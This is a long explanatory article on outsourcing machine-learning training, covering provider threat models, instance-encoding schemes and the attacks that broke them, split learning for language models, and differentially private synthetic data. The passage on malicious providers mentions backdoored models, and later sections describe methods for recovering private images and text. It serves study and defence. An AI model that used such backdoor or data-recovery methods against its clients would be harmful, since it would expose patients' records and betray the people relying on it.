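# Outsourced machine-learning training: keeping data and hyperparameters private and checking the returned model

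## What does a client hand over when it outsources training?

In outsourced machine-learning training, a client pays a provider to train a model on the client's data. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on examples. This takes expensive processors and people who know how to run them, and many organisations with good data have neither. But the data that customers upload are often what sets them apart from their competitors, as Hunt, Song and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Chiron*, an early design for a private training service.

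The provider may be a cloud operator, a contractor, or a company that sells fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new examples. The provider can usually see the client's data, but its own work is hidden from the client. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this second problem as a visibility gap, in which clients supply data and settings but cannot independently check whether the provider did what the contract required.

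A hospital that wants a language model to draft letters to its patients' family doctors will serve as a running example. It has tens of thousands of patient notes but only a couple of data analysts and no suitable processors, so it sends the job to an outside provider. At least one real hospital trained its model in-house instead. *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model* describes a team that tuned Meta's LLaMA-3 model on 14,479 physician letters within the hospital's own infrastructure, and so avoided sharing them with any AI host. The tuned model learned the hospital's letter style, including signatures with the physicians' correct titles. The untuned model produced nothing usable when the team asked it to summarise cases, which is roughly why a hospital would want to train a model.

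### What happens in a training step

Training is a loop. The computer runs the model on a small batch of examples, measures how wrong the outputs are (the loss), and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla L(W_t; B_t)$$

Here $W_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps and $B_t$ for the current batch. The gradient $\nabla L$ measures how fast the loss rises as each weight rises, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales each update. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, equal to 2. If the input is 1 and the right answer is 3, the squared-error loss is (2 − 3)² = 1 and the gradient is 2 × (2 − 3) × 1 = −2. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 2.2, and the loss on that example falls to 0.64. Training a language model repeats this process with billions of weights. Most real runs use a more complex rule such as AdamW,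 which also keeps running averages of past gradients for each weight.

Outsourcing exposes so much because the provider needs the batch, the current weights, the learning rate and the architecture to compute the right-hand side of the formula. The architecture is the layout of the model's layers, and the gradient can't be computed without it. Any method that hides this information from the provider has to change what the batch contains, the form in which the numbers reach the processor, or who can look inside the processor while it works.

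Hyperparameters are the settings that someone chooses before training starts. They include the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps and the regularisation strength, which is how heavily the loss penalises a complicated model. A bad choice can ruin a model even when the data is good. Finding good settings can take many failed runs, so they may be worth hiding. Hunt and colleagues suggest that commercial services keep their hyperparameters from customers partly for this reason.

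A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. To resume an AdamW run exactly, the optimizer's running averages must be saved too. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025), the client orders training in short pieces and downloads a checkpoint after each one. A run of 10,000 steps in pieces of 500 would give the client 20 checkpoints.

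LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training only small added matrices. For example, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA keeps these fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training so few numbers takes less computation while performance stays strong, according to *Overview of RAG-based and LLM-based approaches to personalization in healthcare AI applications*. If the hospital starts from a public model, the thin matrices are the only part of the result trained on its patients' notes.

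A commitment fixes the contents of a file without revealing them, so that any later change can be detected. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. The hospital can hash its notes before sending them, and the provider can hash the model it starts from. Jin and colleagues assume that the provider publishes the hash of its starting model. Neither side can then swap its file unnoticed, but errors already in the notes will remain. A hash alone may not hide a secret that has few plausible values. If the hospital commits to a learning rate without mixing in a random number, the provider can hash every plausible learning rate and look for the match.

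### Three ways to outsource

Even if the hospital only rents processors and runs its own code on them, the provider's administrators control the operating system, and ordinary training leaves data and weights readable in memory. Hunt and colleagues therefore count the machine's owner, a curious administrator, and an intruder who has taken over the system among the possible attackers.

A newer option falls between renting and buying a finished service. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a product in which the customer writes the training loop and calls four functions that run on the company's processors to generate text, compute gradients, update the weights and save the state. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises a similar split. The hospital would keep its loop in-house, including the code that picks examples or scores outputs. It would still send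 the examples to the provider, and Tinker stores the checkpoints.

The client could instead hire a contractor that returns a trained model. In the set-up that Jia and colleagues study, the client submits the training set, training procedure, architecture and hyperparameters, and gets the trained weights back. A client without the expertise may leave the design to the contractor, in which case it learns the hyperparameters only if the contract requires the contractor to disclose them. Either way, the client receives the weights and can test them for as long as it likes, but no technical measure stops the contractor from keeping a copy.

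The remaining option is a fine-tuning service that keeps the model. The hospital uploads notes, picks a few settings, and then sends queries to the tuned model. In 2018, Hunt and colleagues found that Google's Prediction API, one such service, hid every detail of design and training, while Amazon's service let users choose a few settings, such as model size and number of iterations, and hid the rest. Bedrock, the current service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, still manages and stores the customer's tuned model, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*.

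| Arrangement | Data | Hyperparameters | Architecture | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented processors | Client; provider can read them on its machine | Client; provider can read them on its machine | Client; provider can read it on its machine | Client; provider can read them on its machine |
| Contractor returns a model | Client and contractor | Contractor; client too if it set them | Contractor; client too, at latest on delivery | Contractor; client on delivery |
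| Service keeps the model | Client and provider | Provider; client sees only those it may set | Provider; client too if the base model is public | Provider only |

The provider appears in every cell of the table, but the client appears in fewer cells further down, which has practical consequences. Jin and colleagues report that OpenAI's customers had tuned hundreds of thousands of models, but OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining active customers can start no new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires the base model beneath them, so a hospital that had tuned its letter-writer there would not control how long the model stayed available.

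The model's weights can also reveal training data. AWS warns customers that a tuned model can reproduce some of its training data, and advises them to filter out confidential material before tuning. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that a finished model discloses something about its data even if nobody can watch the training, and that researchers have repeatedly extracted training examples from models. Removing names from the notes gives only limited protection. *Learning to Diagnose Privately* observes that device identifiers, drug names and patterns of context can survive in a model tuned on de-identified reports.

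In most of these arrangements, the client relies on the provider's promises. AWS promises not to keep training data after the job ends, and states that the companies whose base models it hosts have no access to the accounts where those models run. OpenAI commits not to train on business customers' data by default, but its policy, as captured by ConductAtlas in July 2026, lets authorised employees and specialised outside contractors access stored data for certain purposes. American hospitals also use a business associate agreement, a contract under the health-privacy law HIPAA. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* reports that its team signed such agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before sending them clinical notes for analysis, though not for training. The providers may well keep all these promises, but the client has no way to check.

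Some large companies no longer find that good enough. In September 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* reported that these firms were demanding new guarantees or cutting back their use. They were reacting to Anthropic's decision in June to retain customer data from its Fable model, which the company justified as a check against misuse, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. Nvidia kept Fable for less sensitive work such as open-source software, and Booz Allen barred it from work on proprietary security software, according to 李's *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用*. These restrictions concern the use of finished models more than training, so they are only indirect evidence of demand for private training. Still, a training job sends out the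 whole dataset at once, so companies probably worry about it at least as much. They could run open models on their own equipment, but Forlini's *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (2026) notes that this takes more technical expertise, which clients who outsource training often lack.

### Curious, lazy and malicious providers

How much protection the hospital needs depends on what it fears the provider might do. An honest-but-curious provider trains as agreed but tries to learn what it can from everything that passes through its machines. A lazy provider wants to save money, so it might run 3,000 of the 10,000 steps and bill for all of them, or secretly start from a smaller model. A malicious provider may depart from the agreement in any way, and Jin and colleagues list biases and backdoors among the possible results. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when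 an input carries a secret trigger.

These labels describe the assumptions behind a defence, not the conduct of any particular firm. Hunt and colleagues designed against malicious providers, though they assumed that real providers don't want to steal data and would willingly give up access to it if that attracted more customers. A bribed administrator at an honest company can still do everything a malicious provider can.

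Laziness is technically a mild form of malice, but it is treated separately because a provider that skips work to save money has no reason to spend more on hiding the fraud than the honest work would have cost. A saboteur might spend more, so spot checks that would deter a lazy provider can fail against a saboteur.

### Four goals

The hospital wants four things from the arrangement:

- The provider should not learn what is in the patient notes. This is private data.
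- Nor should it learn the hyperparameters and design choices that the hospital paid to discover, which are its private settings.
- It should run the agreed steps, on the agreed notes, from the agreed starting model. This is correct training.
- The letters should be right, and about equally right for different groups of patients. This is an accurate and fair model.

Training on encrypted data can keep the data private, but it hides the training settings only partly. *Silenzio* (2025) is a system in which the provider trains a model on encrypted data without holding the key. It handles only multilayer perceptrons, which are far simpler than language models. If the hospital could train its letter-writing model the same way, the provider could not read any of the notes. But because the provider runs the training loop, it could still count the steps.

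*Silenzio* does not guarantee correct training, because it assumes an honest-but-curious provider and has no mechanism for detecting one that departs from the protocol. The provider could run a tenth of the steps and return the encrypted result. The hospital might catch that by testing the model on notes it had held back, which is the check Hunt and colleagues expect clients to make. But such a test can miss deliberate tampering. In *Winning the Battle for Secure ML*, Maaroof (2025) describes a trainer that returns a backdoored model which still meets the client's accuracy requirement. Even if the provider runs every step correctly, the model may be unfair. If the hospital's doctors have for years written shorter, vaguer letters about patients who needed an interpreter, a model trained on those letters will tend to do the same.

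## Can a dataset be disguised before it is sent?

A hospital that doesn't want its provider to read its records could scramble them in a way that a computer can still learn from. Researchers call this instance encoding. The client transforms each training example, often with a secret key, and sends only the results. The provider then runs its ordinary training code on them, which is faster than the heavy arithmetic of training on encrypted data. In *Disguised-Nets* (Sharma and Chen, 2019), disguising an image took less than 10 milliseconds, and standard image networks could train on the results without modification.

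The disguise covers only the data. The provider still sees the learning rate, the number of steps and the model's layout, which systems such as Amalgam also try to hide. The provider usually sees the labels too, even if only in coded or mixed form.

Most designs are for images, because a model can still learn from pixels that a program has blurred, blended or rotated. Altering text is more likely to destroy what the model needs to learn. Suppose for now that the hospital wants a model that spots pneumonia on chest X-rays.

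### Noise and fake examples

*Privacy-preserving Machine Learning through Data Obfuscation* (Zhang, He and Lee, 2018) proposes a function called OBFUSCATE that the client runs before uploading anything. To hide particular examples, the function adds random noise to them. To hide a fact about a whole group, such as how many patients came from one clinic, it adds made-up examples that shift the statistics. OBFUSCATE defeated four attacks from earlier research while reducing accuracy by less than 5%.

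That loss of accuracy is small partly because the client can choose which examples to protect, whereas a hospital would have to protect all of them. In *Dataset Obfuscation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) added noise to every example in two standard collections of small pictures, and accuracy fell as the noise grew. The client can get a provable privacy guarantee by calibrating the noise to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what the client releases, but this also tends to reduce accuracy.

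### Mixing images and flipping signs

Huang, Song, Li and Arora tried to avoid this trade-off with *InstaHide* (2020), which won a Bell Labs Prize. The client blends each private image with another private image and a few public ones, then flips the sign of each pixel at random:

$$\tilde{x} = \sigma \circ (\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \lambda_3 p_1 + \dots + \lambda_k p_{k-2})$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are private images and the $p$'s are public images. The weights $\lambda$ are random and add up to 1, and $\sigma$ is a random list of $+1$s and $-1$s that multiplies the blend pixel by pixel. The client mixes the two private labels with the same weights.

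In a small example, each image has two pixels with values between −1 and 1. The hospital's X-rays are A = (0.8, −0.4) and B = (0.2, −0.6), the public pictures are (0.3, 0.1) and (−0.4, −0.2), and their weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, in that order. The first pixel of the blend is 0.32 + 0.06 + 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.40, and the second is −0.16 − 0.18 + 0.02 − 0.02 = −0.34. If the random signs flip only the first pixel, the provider receives (−0.40, −0.34). If A shows pneumonia and B is healthy, the label is 0.4 pneumonia and 0.3 healthy.

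This looks nothing like either X-ray, but the provider can drop the minus signs and recover the size of each blended pixel, 0.40 and 0.34. It can also read the weights of A and B off the label. Now suppose that the hospital blends A and B again, with weights 0.2 and 0.5 and two other public pictures that together add −0.01 to the first pixel. The provider sees a pixel of size 0.25. If it treats the public pictures as noise, it has two equations for the first pixels of A and B:

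$$0.4a + 0.3b = 0.40, \qquad 0.2a + 0.5b = 0.25$$

The solution is about 0.89 and 0.14, and the true values are 0.8 and 0.2. More encodings would bring the estimates closer, because the public pictures tend to cancel out. InstaHide normally produces more, since it encodes every image again for each pass through the data, and accurate models need many passes.

### Recovering the hidden images

In practice the provider doesn't know which encodings share an X-ray, and the unknown signs make the equations harder to solve. InstaHide's designers thought an attack would have to search through combinations of public images. They posted a challenge with 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, where each encoding blended six pictures. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) recovered close copies of all 100 private images in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*

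They first took absolute values to remove the effect of the sign flips. Next they encoded images of their own and trained a neural network to judge whether two encodings shared a private image. It was right on 91% of pairs it had not seen. They ran it on every pair in the challenge and sorted the encodings into 100 clusters, one for each private image. A second network compared each encoding with four members of a cluster to judge whether it belonged there, and was right 96% of the time. Each encoding belongs to two clusters, so each private image had gone into about 100 encodings. Finally, they used gradient descent to search for the 100 images that would leave the least noise unexplained.

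The challenge took them less than an hour. A test on 5,000 encodings they made themselves took two hours on a GPU and two on a CPU, not counting the time to train the comparison network, which they trained once and reused. Any company that sells model training has the computing power to do this.

Blending in more public pictures makes the attack work better, because the sum of many pictures behaves more like plain noise. The client could instead encode each image only once, which would lose some accuracy but leave the provider with nothing to cluster. Carlini and colleagues had another attack for that case. It requires knowing the whole public collection, so the client would have to keep that collection secret. On 100 encodings that each contained three public pictures, the attack identified all three in 69% of cases, and subtracting them left a nearly perfect copy of the private image.

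### Why useful encodings leak

Carlini and colleagues also argued that the problem goes beyond InstaHide. If the provider can train a model to detect pneumonia from encoded X-rays, then with suitable labels it could train others to detect a pacemaker or predict whether the patient is over 60. To tell which of two candidate X-rays the hospital encoded, the provider could run these models on the encoded image and check which candidate better matches their predictions. The proof requires many independent properties, each true of half the patients. Under its bound, models with a 10% error rate would let the provider choose correctly about 90% of the time.

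The argument assumes that the provider can encode examples of its own, which a secret key would normally prevent. Another of their theorems drops this assumption but proves much less. For any encoding that lets a model reach even 51% accuracy on ordinary images, there are two datasets of $n$ correctly labelled examples, identical except for one example, that an attacker can tell apart slightly better than by guessing. The guaranteed advantage is roughly $0.33/n$, or about 0.00003 for 10,000 X-rays, which a cryptographer would count as a break but a hospital probably wouldn't.

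An encoding that hid everything except the diagnosis would have to make all pneumonia X-rays look alike, so the encoder would have to distinguish them from the other X-rays. Carlini and colleagues proved that anyone could extract an almost perfect classifier from such an encoder, so the hospital would have little reason to pay for training.

These theorems are about telling candidates apart. They don't rule out an encoding that stops anyone from rebuilding the picture, which may be all a hospital wants, so each scheme still needs its own test.

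### Secret random networks

In *NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021), the hospital's secret key is a neural network with random weights. The hospital cuts each X-ray into patches and runs every patch through the network. Before the last layer, it adds secret numbers that mark the patch's position. It then shuffles the processed patches into a new order for each image and can publish them with the diagnoses for anyone to train on. On two collections of chest X-rays, models trained on the disguised images were nearly as accurate as models trained on the originals.

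NeuraCrypt came with a proof of perfect privacy, but only for an ideal encoder that swaps every possible image for a random one with the same label. Nobody can build that encoder without knowing every image and its label. Yala and colleagues used a random network to approximate it, said that the proof did not cover their network, and invited others to attack it.

One of their challenges was to match a set of original X-rays to the encoded versions, which were given in scrambled order. Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, matched all 14,643 correctly in under six hours on a single machine. They did so for both versions of the challenge, one of which used a deeper secret network.

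Carlini and colleagues generated random encoders and trained a model to judge whether an encoded patch came from a given original patch. It was right at most 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Combining its judgments across the patches of an image raised accuracy above 95%, but that is still too low to reliably find one X-ray among thousands, and the first attempt matched only about 2% of the images. However, because of the position markers, encoded patches from the same place tend to resemble each other, which allowed the researchers to put the shuffled patches back in order. They could then match about half of the images, and further rounds matched the rest.

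In a reply printed in full in the attack paper, NeuraCrypt's designers pointed out that an attacker who has all the originals has no reason to attack. They had set a second challenge, in which the attacker has only the encoded images and other public X-rays, and nobody had solved it. Carlini and colleagues conceded that their attack doesn't work in that setting, but argued that a scheme can pass the second challenge and still be completely insecure, and that an attacker could get some originals by visiting the hospital as a patient. Encoded records also have to stay private more or less forever, so a better attack ten years from now would expose everything the hospital releases today.

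A contractor's position is somewhere between the two challenges. It would not have all the original X-rays, but it might get a few from staff who are patients or from a leak. Carlini and colleagues count about 30 million weights in the secret network and about half a million equations from each matched pair of original and encoded images, so 60 pairs would be enough to determine the network. I doubt a large hospital could keep leaks below 60 X-rays over a decade.

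### Secret rotations

Disguised-Nets uses simpler mathematics. The client cuts each image into blocks and multiplies each block by a secret random matrix, which amounts to a rotation. The matrix differs from block to block but is the same for every image. The client can also shuffle the blocks and add noise first:

$$G(X_{ij}) = R_j(X_{ij} + \Delta_{ij})$$

where $X_{ij}$ is block $j$ of image $i$, $R_j$ is the secret matrix and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the noise. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Sharma and Chen got 89.3% accuracy with the disguise and 93.4% without. On a set of faces the figures were 90.6% and 94.3%. They left out the shuffling in both cases, since it lowered accuracy.

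Sharma and Chen argue that their scheme is secure because there are too many possible matrices to try one by one. This is weak evidence. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet people solve such ciphers as puzzles by counting letters. Sharma and Chen also found that a network trained on undisguised images was bad at recognising disguised ones. But the provider is hired to train a network on the disguised images, so it would have little reason to rely on one trained on undisguised images.

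The method assumes that the provider never sees an original next to its disguised version. If it did, and the client had added no noise, the provider could compute the secret matrix for any block whose pixels form an invertible matrix as $R = GX^{-1}$, where $X$ is the original block and $G$ is the disguised one. With noise, the provider would need more pairs and could only estimate $R$.

*Secure-by-Disguise* (Rojas, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the disguise against attackers who have a limited number of such pairs. Chen, who co-designed Disguised-Nets, also co-wrote this study. On four sets of medical images, including breast tissue slides and colonoscopy pictures, reconstruction worked much less well than it had on small everyday photographs. The rotated images remained useful for sorting whole pictures into classes, but were much worse for outlining a wound or a polyp, which requires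 knowing where things are. The results are encouraging for the hospital's pneumonia model, but neither study proves that the disguise would withstand a cleverer attack than the ones tried.

### Why text is harder

The hospital's letters need a different approach, such as split learning, in which the client runs part of the model on its own machine. For a language model, the client typically runs the first few layers and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to the provider. The provider runs the middle layers, which require most of the computation, and sends its results back. The client then runs the last layer, computes the loss, and exchanges gradients with the provider so that training can continue. The letters never leave the hospital as text, but the two sides must exchange data at every training step.

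This arrangement leaks much more with language models than with image classifiers. An image classifier's target is one label, such as "pneumonia", while a language model learns to predict each next word. For "the patient takes metformin daily", the inputs are "the patient takes metformin" and the targets are "patient takes metformin daily", so anyone who learns the targets has almost the whole sentence. A provider with a copy of the last layer can learn them by applying that layer to its own results and reading off the predicted words. Keeping the tuned last layer secret hardly helps when the starting model is public, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the original layer works almost as well.

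Adding enough noise to the activations to stop the provider from decoding them would also ruin the training, because the provider decodes them with the same next-word predictor that the client is trying to improve. In *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a defence that adds noise to the numbers representing each word and then substitutes the closest real word, which formally guarantees a relaxed form of differential privacy. At the noise levels they used for a set of mental-health conversations, their strongest attack still recovered nearly all the text.

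### PrivPair

Jin and colleagues' own method, PrivPair, adds two small networks that stay with the client. The first distorts the activations before they go to the provider, and the second corrects the results that come back so that the client's last layer can use them. The client trains both networks together on public text to keep the correction accurate, and also trains the first to make the provider's predictions wrong. The provider's middle layers stay frozen, because training them on distorted activations would spoil them for normal use. When the job ends, the client can discard both networks, and the provider has a complete working model.

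The team tested PrivPair on four language models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The table shows how well the strongest of their four attacks worked on the mental-health conversations, and how accurately the models sorted banking requests. The attack score measures the overlap between recovered and original words, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Attack score, no defence | Attack score, PrivPair | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, PrivPair |
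|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.99 | 0.11 | 64.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama 8B | 0.99 | 0.27 | 70.9% | 66.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.95 | 0.18 | 77.9% | 75.9% |
| Ministral 14B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 76.9% | 75.1% |

The other three attacks scored 0.05 or less against PrivPair. Total training time rose by just under 40%, mostly because the two small networks had to be trained first, so the increase would be proportionally smaller for longer jobs. Jin and colleagues measured this on a single processor, so the figure excludes any delay from sending activations over a network. The client's part of the 3-billion-weight model and the two extra networks together took up about 2.8 gigabytes on a small 8-gigabyte board, so a hospital with modest equipment could handle the client's share of the work.

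PrivPair's theorem is about whether training converges and does not cover privacy. The client also uploads its updated layers at regular intervals, and Jin and colleagues did not study attacks on those uploads.

A bigger gap is that the strongest attack tested on PrivPair relies on a decoder that turns activations back into text, and this decoder was trained only on undistorted activations. PrivPair argues that the provider could not retrain it, because the distorting network never leaves the client and the provider would therefore have no examples of distorted activations matched with their text. NeuraCrypt's secret network never left the hospital either, but Carlini and colleagues got around that by generating similar encoders themselves. A provider could try the same with PrivPair, since the training recipe is public. It might also find matched examples in the data, because hospital letters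 are full of standard openings and closings it could guess.

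## Can synthetic data be sent instead of real data?

Instance encoding gives the provider an altered copy of every real record, and a good enough attack may undo the alteration. A client can instead send synthetic data, meaning artificial records that resemble its real ones. The hospital would generate letters about patients who don't exist, and the provider would train on them with its ordinary code.

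Artificial records can still expose real patients. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues warn in their survey *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) that a generator trained on real letters can memorise some of them and write near-copies. A synthetic letter might then describe a real patient under another name. To prevent this, the hospital can use differential privacy to limit how much any one patient influences what it sends.

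### What differential privacy promises

The formal definition applies to a randomised procedure $M$ that turns a dataset into a release, such as a batch of synthetic letters. Take any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible releases,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

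A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger privacy. Suppose an insurer suspects that a woman was a patient, and searches the synthetic letters for her unusual combination of illnesses. Without her record, such a letter would have a 1% chance of appearing. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7, so with her record the chance is at most 2.7% (ignoring $\delta$). An insurer that started at even odds and found the letter could be at most 73% sure that she was a patient. If $\varepsilon$ is 10, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the formula would allow the insurer to be 99.995% sure.

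These are upper limits, even for an attacker who knows every other record. Real attackers usually know less, which may be why practitioners accept $\epsilon$ values up to 10, although Ponomareva and colleagues consider the privacy guarantee strong only for values below 1. The other parameter, $\delta$, allows a small chance that the limit fails. A common choice is $1/n^{1.1}$ for $n$ records, or about 1 in 54,000 for 20,000 patients.

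The guarantee covers whatever the client counts as one record. If the hospital counts letters, the guarantee for a patient with ten letters can be ten times weaker in $\varepsilon$, so the hospital should count patients. The $\varepsilon$ values of separate releases also add up, so a patient whose record goes into a new batch every year at $\varepsilon = 1$ has a total $\varepsilon$ of 10 after ten years.

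Differential privacy protects the patients but not the hospital's own secrets. Good synthetic data preserves overall patterns, so the provider could still learn which drugs the hospital prefers. This protection may be of little use to a company whose customer patterns are its main advantage over competitors.

### Where the private step happens

The standard way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which changes the gradient in every training step. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, give the rule as

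$$\bar g = \frac{1}{|B|}\left(\sum_{i \in B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

$g_i$ is the gradient from example $i$ in the batch $B$. If a gradient is longer than the limit $C$, the computer shrinks it to length $C$ so that no single example can change the weights too much. It then adds random noise, scaled by $\sigma$, to hide the influence that remains.

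If the provider runs DP-SGD on the hospital's letters, people who later use the model can learn little about any one patient. But the provider still reads every letter, and the hospital can't tell whether the provider added the noise. Sha and colleagues instead assume that the data owner trains the model on its own machines, which keeps the data from everyone else but means the training isn't outsourced.

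With private generation, the hospital runs only the private step, which produces synthetic letters, and the provider does the rest. The provider can read the letters, label them, keep them forever and train any number of models on them without weakening the privacy guarantee, because any calculation on a differentially private release is itself differentially private. This holds even if the provider is malicious and has unlimited computing power. By contrast, NeuraCrypt and PrivPair are safe only as long as nobody finds a better attack.

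### Training a private generator

The most direct method is for the hospital to download an open language model, fine-tune it on the real letters with DP-SGD, and have it write new ones. The hospital then sends the synthetic letters to the provider and keeps or deletes the fine-tuned model. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) describes this as the dominant approach for private text.

Training a generator with a privacy guarantee takes a lot of data and computing power. Ponomareva and colleagues say that a client typically needs at least tens of thousands of records, counted in the unit the guarantee protects, such as patients. A large hospital might have that many patients, but a small clinic would not. In *ContinuousBench* (2026), Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues used batches 16 times larger than in ordinary training and about 5.3 times as many processor hours. This method therefore requires suitable processors,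 which the hospital lacked when it chose to outsource. The hospital could train a small generator and have the provider train a bigger model on the synthetic letters, but those letters can't contain anything the small generator failed to learn.

### Private Evolution

Lin, Gopi and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*, avoided training altogether. Their method, Private Evolution, only sends requests to an existing generator and selects among its outputs. They designed it for images, and later researchers adapted it to text. For the hospital, it would work roughly as follows:

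1. The hospital asks the generator for a few thousand letters, with a prompt that contains nothing from its records.
2. On its own computer, it finds the candidate that each real letter most resembles and gives that candidate one vote.
3. It adds random noise to every candidate's total and sets low totals to zero.
4. It picks candidates at random, favouring those with high totals, and asks the generator for variations on them.
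5. The variations become the new candidates, and the hospital repeats the process from step 2.

If each patient has one letter, removing a patient changes one total by one vote in each round, and the noise has to hide that change across all the rounds combined. Ten rounds at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$ need noise with a standard deviation of about 12 votes. A candidate that resembles 140 real letters would easily survive this noise, but one that resembles the hospital's three cases of a rare disease would be almost indistinguishable from one that resembles none.

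The hospital's requests depend on its records only through the noisy totals, so the guarantee also holds against the company that runs the generator, even if that company is the training provider. Lin and colleagues tested only models they ran themselves, but according to *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025), Microsoft and Apple have since adopted the method.

On CIFAR-10, Private Evolution reached a given image quality at $\varepsilon = 0.67$, while the best earlier method, which fine-tuned a generator, needed $\varepsilon = 32$. It did worse on slides of lymph node tissue, which look nothing like the everyday photographs its generator had learned from. A classifier trained on the synthetic slides detected cancer with 80.3% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 10$, compared with 91.1% for the fine-tuned generator and 50% for guessing. *MAPLE* (2026) explains that when the first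 candidates are far from the private data, the process can take many more rounds or make little progress. A hybrid method, *DP-RFT* (2026), may help by using the noisy votes as a reward to train the generator without showing it any individual record, but the client would again have to pay for training.

### What a model learns from private text

*Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) produced private imitations of 75,316 medical abstracts. A small model trained on the original abstracts correctly predicted the next word of real abstracts 34.6% of the time, and one trained on the imitations did nearly as well.

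Liu and colleagues argue that tests like this are too easy, because a model can get better at predicting words by picking up the style of the text without learning any of its facts. They built two collections of about 200,000 documents whose contents could not have been in their models' training data. One describes invented creatures, and the other consists of news published after the models were trained. They asked about facts that appeared in roughly 200 or more documents, which a private method should be able to preserve. The table shows how often a model with 4 billion weights answered correctly when a model of the same size had written the synthetic text.

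| Training text | Invented creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Real documents | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic, no privacy guarantee | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Synthetic text can evidently carry facts, since synthetic text made without a privacy guarantee did almost as well as the real documents. Differential privacy removed nearly all of that benefit, even at $\varepsilon = 100$, where the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the news model did worse than with no extra training. Yet the private text still looked much like the original, with the creature texts falling only from 0.83 to 0.73 on a standard measure of resemblance.

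Private Evolution did no better. At $\varepsilon = 10$, a smaller model trained on its output correctly answered 0.2% of the creature questions, compared with 1.0% before training. This isn't surprising, because the method selects from what the generator can already write, and the generator had no information about the creatures. The method is also slow. Each synthetic document took seven paraphrases in each of ten rounds, so 20,000 documents required about 1.4 million.

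Liu and colleagues also trained the final model directly on the real documents with DP-SGD, and it did only slightly better than with synthetic data, so the synthetic step is not the main problem. They suspect the problem is that DP-SGD shrinks long gradients, which affects names and numbers most because the model predicts them poorly and their gradients are therefore long.

Whether synthetic data would work for the hospital depends on what it wants the model to learn. Private synthetic letters could probably teach the model the usual layout and tone, and a good open model already knows general medicine. The synthetic letters probably wouldn't teach it a treatment protocol that only this hospital uses, even if 200 of the real letters describe it. Facts about a single patient should be lost, since that is the purpose of the privacy guarantee, but unusual cases that doctors would want the model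 to handle well will tend to be lost too.

### Tables

Tables of lab results or billing codes take less computation to synthesize. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (Tran, Backurs and colleagues, 2026) adapts Private Evolution to tables by replacing the generator with simple random changes. The program starts with random rows, holds a noisy vote, and then changes some categories and slightly shifts the numbers in the winning rows. It runs on ordinary processors, and in one test it was 28 times faster than AIM, a leading method, so the hospital could run it in-house.

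The loss of accuracy can still be large. Tran and colleagues chose two datasets in which the right answer depends on many columns at once. At $\varepsilon = 1$, classifiers trained on the new method's synthetic tables reached 49.4% and 63.7% accuracy, compared with 80.8% and 78.0% for classifiers trained on the real tables and 23.2% and 59.5% for those trained on AIM's synthetic tables. On simpler tables, AIM was about one percentage point better than the new method.

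### Synthetic text without a guarantee

These losses may lead a client to leave out the noise. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested what could then leak. They planted texts called canaries in collections of film reviews and news, repeating each one 12 times, and fine-tuned a language model on these collections without differential privacy. The model then wrote synthetic reviews and news. An attacker who saw only this synthetic text counted which pairs of words occurred together and used the counts to judge whether a given canary had been in the training data.

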